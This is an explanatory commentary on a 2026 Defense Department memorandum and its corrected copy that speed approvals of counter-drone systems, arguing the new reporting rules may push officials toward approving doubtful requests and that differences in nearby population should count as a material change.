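On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. The department's announcement, as it appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, assigns this duty to the officials who approve requests.

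A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November, with minor changes that mostly concern which lawyer receives the completed legal reviews. Vincent (2026) writes in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

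The memorandum covers approvals for counter-drone systems, many of which have an operator. It does not address autonomy itself or change the existing rules on operational use. It aims to shorten delays that leave a base without a defence, such as a three-month wait for a radio frequency. The ten seconds an operator takes to identify a drone is a different kind of delay, because it slows a defence that already exists. An official who cited the memorandum as a reason to remove human approval from a weapon would be confusing these two delays.

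Its reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because officials will refuse too many requests if the approval process records only the dangers of approving them. But the new rules may lead to too many approvals. Each refusal needs a signed explanation and goes to the task force, and an applicant who has no answer after 30 days must notify the secretary's office. Officials who are short of time may find it easier to approve a doubtful request than to defend a refusal. Recording the expected harm from approving and from refusing on the same form would correct this.

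Hegseth also told officials to reuse earlier approvals and test results, and to grant temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule saves time when two similar bases face similar drones. But if one base is in a desert and the other is next to a fishing harbour, officials should treat the difference in the number of people nearby as a material change, even if the equipment is identical.
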